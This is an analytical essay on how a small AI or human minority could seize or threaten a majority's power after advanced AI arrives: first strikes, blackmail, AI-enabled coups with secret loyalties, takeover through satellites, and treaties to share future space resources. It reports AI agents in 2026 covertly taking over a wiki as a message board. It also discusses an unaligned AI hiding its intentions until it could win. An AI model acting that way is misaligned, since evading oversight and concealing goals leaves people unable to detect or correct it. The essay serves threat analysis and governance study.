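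A rival could launch many rockets at once, or jam, hack or destroy the interceptors. It could also threaten war on Earth. The cost estimates assume that rockets launch from today's fixed sites, so mobile launchers would presumably raise the costs. Stone and his co-authors think there is about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the leader a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome. They see about a 5% chance that locking others out leads to complete domination. In the remaining 10%, power in space reflects power on Earth.

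A lockout of this kind would be a contest between countries, but an unaligned AI might also want computers in orbit. Governments could cut the power to a dangerous AI's data centre on the ground, but Leicht points out in *Escape velocity* that this wouldn't work for computers in space. *AI takeover using space assets* concludes that controlling satellites would help an AI spy, disrupt and coerce, but probably wouldn't be enough for a lasting takeover.

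### Could a hidden 1% strike first?

A minority that controls weapons may not need to outgrow the majority. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* argued that the winner of an AI race could use its robot factories to build billions of drones. Some of Christiano's critics think that far less would be enough. One commenter on his post compared the strategy-stealing assumption to a duel in which a slow gunman plans to copy a fast one, but learns that he should shoot first only after he has been shot. The commenter thought that a group with only 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win with current technology, because it could hide until it was ready to kill nearly everyone in a single attack.

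Another commenter answered that the assumption doesn't tell people to wait and imitate. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't help people who don't know they are in a duel. They would need to have been looking for enemies already, and they couldn't shoot first at everyone who might be dangerous.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even if careful developers learn to control their AI, someone careless will eventually build one that isn't under control. He doubted that the careful developers' AI could protect the world from it. An unaligned AI could start a pandemic, a war or a food shortage, or even remove the oxygen from the air, and people couldn't do the same to it because it doesn't eat or breathe. People would also obey laws, argue among themselves and hesitate to let their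 own AI do anything drastic.

An AI is also physically vulnerable because it needs chips and electricity, which people currently make and maintain. Killing everyone would therefore be suicidal until robots could take over that work. People can also make themselves harder to kill. If a good reusable mask cost $30, one for everybody on Earth would cost about $240 billion, roughly 0.2% of what the world produces in a year. A majority with 99% of resources could easily afford this, plus air filters, food stores and a system to detect new diseases, but somebody would have to decide to pay for them before the attack.

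How far a large majority's money goes depends on the number of targets. Suppose the AI spends everything it has on one attack, and people must spend $r$ units at each of $n$ possible targets to cancel each unit it spends. They can protect all the targets only if

$$n\,r \le 99$$

If people have 99 times an attacker's resources, they can protect 99 targets when defending each one takes as many resources as attacking it, but only nine when defence takes ten times as many. There are thousands of cities, power stations and reservoirs, so people would have to find the attacker early or use defences that work everywhere at once, such as a vaccine.

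| What decides the outcome | Favours the minority if | Favours the majority if |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An attack needs only software or a small laboratory | It needs factories, rare materials or many chips |
| Reach | One attack can spread to everyone | The damage stays local |
| Cost | Defence costs far more than attack | Defence is cheap, or one defence protects many targets |
| Retaliation | Nobody can find the attacker | The attacker depends on equipment people can destroy |
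| Dependence | Robots can run the economy | The attacker still needs human workers |

The history of hidden groups is somewhat reassuring for the majority. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that recruited scientists and wanted to bring about the end of the world, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but killed no one with them. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people at the time. The cult had money and secrecy but made too many technical mistakes, which a capable AI might avoid.

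The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that AIs can hide what they are doing and that people can police them. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board before anyone stopped them, and Forethought reports that OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Although those agents were not planning a war, people did catch them, and an AI that needed years to build up 1% of the world's resources would have many more chances to be noticed.

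The strongest reply to the argument about a hidden 1% is that someone who owns a hundredth of all chips, land and energy is bigger than most countries and can hardly be a secret. But an AI could hide its intentions or behave well until it could win, and the commenter's 0.25% would be even easier to hide. If a few million dollars were enough to kill everyone, shares of resources would have almost no bearing on who survived.

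Nobody knows whether advanced AI will make the world more offence-dominant. It would help people design both diseases and vaccines, and both find and fix security holes. The balance between offence and defence may also differ between places. Carlsmith's audience expected defenders to have the advantage in conflicts between galaxies, but McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas note in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners today think attackers have the advantage in space, because satellites are fragile and follow predictable paths.

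### Half of everything, or nobody gets anything

A group that can destroy the world may prefer to threaten to do so. Christiano considered a group with 1% of resources that demands an even split and threatens to destroy everything if refused.

If people refuse, and the group then carries out its threat with probability $p$, they can expect to keep $0.99(1-p)$ of the total. If they give in, they keep half, so giving in is better for them when $p$ is more than about 49%. If the group demands only a tenth, giving in is better when $p$ is more than about 9%, so a small demand may be more dangerous than a large one.

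People can't copy the group's threat to destroy the world, because they have much more to lose. The group risks its own 1% of resources to get 50%. If it would really carry out the threat, it gains on average by making it whenever the chance that people give in is above $0.01/0.50$, or 2%. A group that doesn't mind an empty world risks nothing. People who made the same threat to get the group's 1% would be risking 99% to gain one more, so they would need to be 99% sure of success, and nobody would believe them anyway.

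Giving in once also invites others to try. If five such groups each took half of what people had left, people would keep about 3% of what they started with.

The obvious response is to commit credibly never to give in. If the group knows that people will refuse whatever happens, it gains nothing by threatening them. But the group can also commit to carrying out its threat, for example by handing the decision to a machine that it can't switch off. Each side then wants to commit first, and if both do so before learning what the other has done, the world ends. A single AI could commit quickly, while ninety-nine human groups would have to agree on a policy, which voters might reverse when the bombs were ready.

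A cleverer defense against blackmail, which Tobias Baumann has called a surrogate goal, is for people's AI systems to treat the loss of something worthless as if it were terrible. For example, the systems might pay as much to save a certain block of platinum as to save the world. A blackmailer who only wants the money could then threaten the platinum instead, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat. However, the blackmailer has to believe that the systems value the platinum this much, and one that would enjoy destroying the world has no reason to switch targets.

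History suggests that threats of this kind work less well than the arithmetic implies. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to change other states' behavior, and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than the rest. Their targets presumably doubted that they would use such weapons over a minor dispute and suffer the consequences. This is reassuring about rivals that want to survive, which would include most AI systems with a use for resources, but we can infer little from it about a rival that doesn't care whether it survives. The only dependable defense against such a rival is to prevent it from getting the means to carry out its threats.

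### Risks that others refuse to take

A reckless minority can endanger everyone without threatening anybody. Suppose a new technology would make its user much richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. An AI that cares only about its share might take that chance at once. If all 99 human groups copied it, and each brought a separate 1% risk, the chance that the world survived would fall from 99% to

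$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

The copiers would keep their shares of a world that probably wouldn't exist.

People add much less risk by copying an AI's use of a dangerous technology if the danger depends on a single unknown fact. For example, if an experiment either destroys the planet every time or never does, one trial is enough to find out which. If people survive the AI's trial, they can then use the technology too. They lose only the time that the AI was ahead, although that could matter a great deal in a contest for space. If each attempt carries a separate risk, people have to stop the AI from making attempts, or else choose between falling behind and adding to the danger.

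### When the minority is human

So far the majority has been people and the minority an AI, but a few people could also use obedient AI to take over from everyone else. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in April 2025 that AI would make coups easier in three ways, which Forethought summarises:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need human supporters.
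2. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
3. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to seize power.

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and some of them have refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but the commanders of the elite unit they were counting on would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Stefan Torges writes in Forethought's newsletter that a fully automated army would lose this safeguard, because it would carry out orders from the top without resistance, whether they came from a president, a hacker or a plotter.

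He takes remedies from the control of nuclear weapons, which also give a few people great force. Codes can confirm that an order is genuine, and separate systems can limit how much of the force one person can direct. Commanders have good reason to want both, but less reason to want a rule that two people must approve an order, or machines that refuse unlawful ones, because these would restrain the commanders themselves.

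An AI that refused unlawful orders would still need to determine which orders were lawful. In a case Davidson describes, a general orders an automated force to seize the Capitol and produces a genuine memorandum from the government's lawyers approving it, but the AI judges the legal reasoning to be bad. Obeying would mean that one corrupt lawyer is enough for a coup, while refusing would mean that a machine has overruled an official whose job is to interpret the law. In another case, the order is legal but would put the whole army under the control of a single terminal, so anyone who got hold of the terminal could command the army.

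If the general's coup succeeded, people would still hold 99% of resources in Christiano's sense. Everyone else's protection depends on AI systems sometimes disobeying their operators, which much alignment research tries to prevent.

The danger of coups also means that humans can't be relied on to stay on the same side. A general who is losing might accept help from an unaligned AI in return for a share of power, and anyone who expected to gain from such a deal would be a poor ally for the other 99%. A government that fears a coup by its own citizens may want to monitor them more closely than it monitors AI. Sharing the best AI systems among several companies and public bodies, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, would make a coup harder, but it would also give a careless or malicious user more chances to cause the kind of disaster Byrnes feared.

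### How 168 Spaniards conquered Peru

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, used the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese admiral Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover. These conquests suggest that a small force can win with better technology and more experience of similar fights, without being vastly more intelligent. But Pizarro's conquest, perhaps the most extreme of the three, also shows that he needed more than technology and experience.

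Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa had an empire of perhaps ten million people and an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. He entered the town with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked with horses, steel swords and a few guns, killed a great many of the attendants and captured Atahualpa. He paid a ransom of several tons of gold and silver, but they executed him the next year.

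Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huáscar, which followed an epidemic that may have killed their father. Huáscar's supporters at first welcomed the Spaniards as liberators. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, also joined the Spaniards. The Huanca later presented a Spanish court in Lima with accounts, kept on knotted cords, of the soldiers, porters and food they had supplied.

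The revolt of 1536 suggests how much these allies mattered. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, besieged Cusco with tens of thousands of men. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city with the help of local allies, whose numbers grew during the siege. Meanwhile, Inca forces trapped several Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges, rolled boulders down on them and killed nearly 200 men. So the Spaniards' weapons alone were not enough once their opponents had learned to counter them. The comparison is imperfect because the gorges also made horses useless, and fresh Spaniards kept arriving by sea.

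Having a single ruler also hurt the Incas. By capturing Atahualpa, Pizarro could give orders to much of the empire for eight months. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no single ruler to capture, and they kept most of their land until the 19th century. A human majority that put all its defences under one command would be easier to coordinate than Atahualpa's divided empire, but an AI that took over that command would capture the whole majority at once.

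## Agreements to divide future resources before anyone knows who will win

Rivals can bargain better before they know which of them will win. Each can promise the other a share of whatever it wins, because each might turn out to be the loser who needs that promise. After the contest, the winner has everything and gains nothing by sharing it. Atahualpa, for example, was already a prisoner when he offered Pizarro a ransom, and paying it did not save him.

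Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. If they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, either might gain control of most of the world's resources. Agreeing in advance to share those resources could leave both better off than racing.

### Why a certain fifth can be worth more than a one-in-five chance of everything

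Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything and will otherwise get nothing. It could instead have a guaranteed 20%. The average share is the same, but most people care more about their first resources than about later ones, since food matters more than a second palace. A simple way to represent this is to value a share at its square root. The guarantee and the gamble are then worth

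$$\sqrt{0.20}\approx 0.45\quad\text{and}\quad 0.20\times\sqrt{1}+0.80\times\sqrt{0}=0.20$$

The country would gain even from a guaranteed 5%, because it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 4%. Its rival has an 80% chance of winning, which it values the same as a guaranteed 64%. So both prefer any split that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36% to the gamble.

A party that values resources in proportion to their amount gains nothing from certainty. It values a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything equally, at 0.20. If both sides are like this, no split can make both better off. If only the stronger side is, the weaker side has to offer it more than its expected share. For example, the weaker side could accept 10%, which is worth 0.32 to it, and leave its rival with 90% instead of an average of 80%.

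People who hold 99% of resources might use the same kind of deal. Suppose they have a 99% chance of winning a war against an unaligned AI and would lose everything otherwise. If the value they place on a share of resources grows with its square root, they would prefer any peace that leaves them more than about 98%. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would have a 1% chance of winning everything, so it would prefer any guaranteed share above 1%. Both sides could therefore accept a peace that gave the AI 1.5%, provided that people could agree to offer it and the AI couldn't take more later.

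### A bargain between two great powers

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. The United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one gains a decisive lead and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. Both value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

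At even odds, the race is worth the same to each side as a certain 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000. If $p$ is the chance that the United States wins, the amount left over after each side gets the least it would accept is

$$10{,}000-10^{4p}-10^{4(1-p)}$$

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
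| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides do better with an even split than by racing, as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. Some deal is possible until the outcome is certain, but the weaker side's bargaining position gets worse as its odds fall.

This assumes that the two sides agree about the odds. If each is 90% sure it will win, each wants at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, and they can still make a deal. If each is 95% sure, each wants at least 6,310, and no division satisfies both. So overconfident leaders could prevent an agreement that would benefit both countries.

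Forethought argues that the parties should also prefer to agree early. If the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 next year, the amount left over falls from 9,800 units to 6,016 if they wait, whoever pulls ahead. But a country that is already ahead may want to wait for better terms. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and both sides think this is equally likely to become 70% or 90%. If they always divide the leftover amount equally, the United States gets about 5,790 units from a deal now and about 6,090 on average from waiting. China could offer it 6,150 now, and both would do better than by waiting.

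In that example, agreeing early saves only about 150 units, because both sides know they will reach a deal later anyway. The main reason to agree early is that one side may soon be strong enough to refuse any deal.

### Deals about wealth and about morality

Individuals could also make early deals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each get 100 units of resources if space turns out to be hugely valuable and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob values every doubling equally. Bob promises Annie 30 of his units if space is hugely valuable, and she promises him 8 of hers if it isn't. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob gains too, because he is better protected against the poor outcome. His original prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5.

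People could also make deals about unsettled moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true. If it is, Ava could do 100 times as much good with each unit of resources, while Ben doesn't care about the theory. Each expects to have 50 units either way. They could agree that Ben will give Ava all his units if the theory is true, and Ava will give Ben 6 of hers if it is false. This nearly doubles the amount of good Ava expects to do, and Ben expects to end up with slightly more resources. They would need an arbiter to decide whether the theory is true, and Forethought suggests using an AI that both trust.

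Such deals could let people who care about the distant future hold more of it without taking anything from anyone who objects. But even with many trading partners, Ava can multiply her resources in the 10% case by at most about ten, however important she thinks that case is.

### Why would the winner keep its promise?

Reputation and the fear of sanctions give states some reason to keep agreements today, but a winner that could take everything would not need goodwill or trade. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that more powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

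An agreement to share may be worth making even if the other side might break it. Suppose the two sides in the 20% example continue racing, but each promises to give the loser its agreed share. If each side would keep its own promise, the weaker side gains from the agreement as long as it sees at least a 31% chance that the stronger side would keep its promise too. The stronger side needs to see at least a 47% chance that the weaker side would. Both would need more confidence if the agreement also required them to slow down, because a side that secretly kept racing could become more likely to win.

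The parties could make cheating less attractive by dealing with each other repeatedly. Each would grow in proportion to its agreed share, and if one grabbed too much, the other would retaliate on a similar scale. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single grab is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited missile defences so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. The United States left it in 2002. AI may be harder to balance than missiles, because a country could develop a decisive technology in secret.

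A shorter agreement would require less of each side. It might cover only the resources people could use in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let its members call for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But as an agreement nears its end, each side has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, because the stronger side will probably get a better deal next time.

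AI could also let a government bind itself to an agreement. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. An AI system could likewise punish a broken promise even when doing so no longer helped its owner, and could match the punishment to the size of the offence. A government might even install AI that would damage its own assets if it cheated, but its rival would have to confirm that the system worked that way.

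The two countries could instead build an enforcer together, such as a joint military force controlled by AI that follows the treaty. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled everyone else. Forethought hopes that two governments that distrust each other could jointly design AI that neither could tamper with, but a hidden flaw in it would still expose both countries at once.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the parties could combine several methods. It also suspects that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to trust. AI-based enforcement requires AI that does what its builders agreed it should do, so it would not help people who had failed to solve alignment.

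Individuals can use courts to enforce agreements, but courts in most common-law countries won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. This matters if governments give everyone a share of space, because most of people's wealth would arrive after they had made their deals. If governments auctioned space resources instead, people could stake money they already had by leaving it with a third party. Governments already auction radio frequencies. The first such auction in America raised over $600 million, though people had treated the idea as a joke when economists first proposed it.

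### How to avoid making a bad bargain permanent

Strong enforcement makes it more important to get the terms right. People might sign away a share of the galaxy because they can't imagine a use for it, and be unable to earn it back once AI does all the work. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in state companies. Inflation had left many people desperate, and most sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the country's industry.

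Forethought considers several safeguards. Governments could require people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or forbid people from staking more than, say, 10% of their future resources. A court or a trusted AI could later cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. Agreements could also cover ownership alone and prohibit harmful uses, such as building weapons.

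Some of these guardrails would weaken the commitment. If a future AI can cancel unwise deals, the side that has to give up resources will have a strong incentive to claim that the deal was unwise. A test of understanding would exclude people who failed it. The 10% limit is cruder but much easier to enforce, and it prevents anyone from losing more than a tenth of their claim through one unwise deal.

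These guardrails offer less protection to people whose governments bargain on their behalf. A dictator who secured a fifth of all future resources would also gain power over everyone living there, perhaps permanently. Forethought still thinks two great powers sharing the future would be better than one ruling it, because people could compare the two systems and the powers could trade with each other. That is plausible, but it would help the dictator's subjects only if they could leave.

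### What space law forbids and leaves open

Most of the resources these agreements would divide are in space, where a temporary lead could become permanent, as *How to make the future better* also argues. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, forbids states from claiming any part of space, including the Moon and planets, by declaration, use or occupation. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But it doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, and a state can leave with one year's notice.

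The Outer Space Treaty doesn't settle who owns material that a company extracts. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to keep what they mine from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have led to international rules for sharing such resources, but fewer than 20 states belong to it, none of them a leading space power.

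This gap matters little while mining means bringing home a few kilograms of rock. But a company that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could take nearly all the Sun's energy while claiming to own only the panels and the electricity, and no territory.

Dede's *Toward an equitable governance of space resources* also finds persistent gaps in the international rules. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that delaying risky activities in space may require more international agreement than is feasible, and that deciding in advance how to allocate property or settle disputes is more promising. MacAskill's *Idea* (2026) proposes a convention at which countries that have verifiably paused AI development would draft treaties on several such questions, including space resources.

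### The AI Futures Project's plan for sharing the stars

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend a future called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries track nearly all AI chips and raise the limit on AI capabilities together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough to prepare.

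Plan A also tries to keep the United States and China in balance. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the two economies started equal and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special zones that all sides can monitor. Around 2040, governments would hand final control of their most dangerous weapons to aligned AI.

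The plan discusses how to divide space only in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the team moved this material out of the main text because descriptions of galaxy auctions might put off officials in Washington. In the epilogue, everyone receives tickets to a share of space and can sell them. Settlers must follow rules, including bans on slavery and torture. The supplement also considers making people wait before they can sell and distributing resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium.

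To protect these claims, the supplement suggests that every spacecraft sent to settle another star carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the settlers from seizing other people's resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. Each settlement needs its own nightwatchman because neighbouring galaxies may not find out about a conquest for millions of years. The nightwatchmen could also stop settlers from burning whole stars to win a race, which is what Carlsmith feared from power maximisers.

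Not everyone expects property rights to last that long. *On owning galaxies*, a post from January 2026, calls it a failure of imagination to think that people will trade AI company shares for galaxies. A commenter replied that AI is likely to follow the rules its company gives it, and that those rules may not tell it to redistribute everyone's wealth. In that case, existing property could survive.

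### Would it make present wealth gaps permanent?

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post, objects that today's rich could buy other people's tickets and own most of space forever. The critic would welcome the rest of Plan A, but denies that this part is acceptable just because the poorest would be rich by today's standards. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if people in the distant future need energy to stay alive, someone with one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

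The critic also worries that the plan gives people reason to take reckless risks to get rich before advanced AI arrives, and to oppose safety rules that might delay their reward, if they believe that their wealth at that point will permanently fix their position. The supplement notes a similar danger in dividing space by bargaining power.

One remedy is to forbid people to sell their tickets. The law already stops people from selling organs, and American law stops them from signing away Social Security benefits. Another remedy is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave each later shell of space to a future contest or vote. A reader replied that people could win later rounds by making copies of themselves. The critic suggested counting each person and their copies as one person.

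In two other replies, readers questioned how long the inequality would last. One reader of the critic's post thought voters might come to favour redistribution, because nobody could still claim that the rich had earned their wealth by working, or hope to get rich by working hard. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the authors' announcement, doubted that all the money on Earth would be enough to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

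Whether that reader is right depends on how much people need the money. Buying every person's ticket for $5,000 each would cost about $40 trillion, a tenth of the world's present productive capital, and many poor people today would accept that price. But Plan A would pay everyone about $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices, so few would have to sell to eat. The Russian precedent is therefore a serious warning if people receive tickets before the payments begin, but a much weaker one if they receive them afterwards. Most people who still sold at a low price would care little about the distant future, but their descendants might care a great deal.

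### Trade between groups with different values

A division doesn't have to give each group exactly what it wants, because the groups can trade afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that people will come to agree about what makes the future good, even with superintelligent advice, but they think trade could still give several groups most of what they value.

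Suppose there are 100 galaxies and two groups, each of which owns half of every galaxy. One group cares only about a good life for people in the Milky Way. The other wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. The first group could trade its half of the other 99 galaxies for the second group's half of the Milky Way. The first group would then have twice as much of what it wants, and the second would have 99 galaxies' worth instead of 50.

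Groups can also share resources without dividing them. If one values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. A small minority could gain a lot from such trades. For example, people who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, as long as this cost the others little.

Trade helps much less when both groups want as much as possible of one specific thing. Two religions that each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, although their values look similar. Either religion might reach a better deal with an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow as people get richer, because they will satisfy their modest wants and spend more on wants that have no limit. An unaligned AI that wants only paperclips would be an equally poor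 trading partner if people wanted the same material for something else.

Threats could undo even large gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result may be worse for him than if they had never met. Alice might gain a further advantage if Bob's conscience stops him from making threats of his own.

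Even rare threats could matter. Suppose the same resources could create either happiness or suffering, and the suffering would be 100 times as bad as the happiness would be good. Using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would then cancel the value of the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and note that researchers publish little about it because describing threats may encourage people to make them.

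A nightwatchman in every settlement could forbid the worst threats, since one of its tasks would be to prevent suffering on a vast scale. But it would have to be stronger than everyone around it and watch them closely. A bug shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every settlement at once, and a bad rule might last forever. The Forethought researchers who developed the idea say they would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that it would enforce only a few narrow rules.

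MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable, or that every group would accept it. A group that expects to gain by making threats has good reason to refuse. Groups that don't yet know whether they will make threats or receive them have less reason to refuse, so a ban would probably be easiest to agree on before anyone divides the resources.
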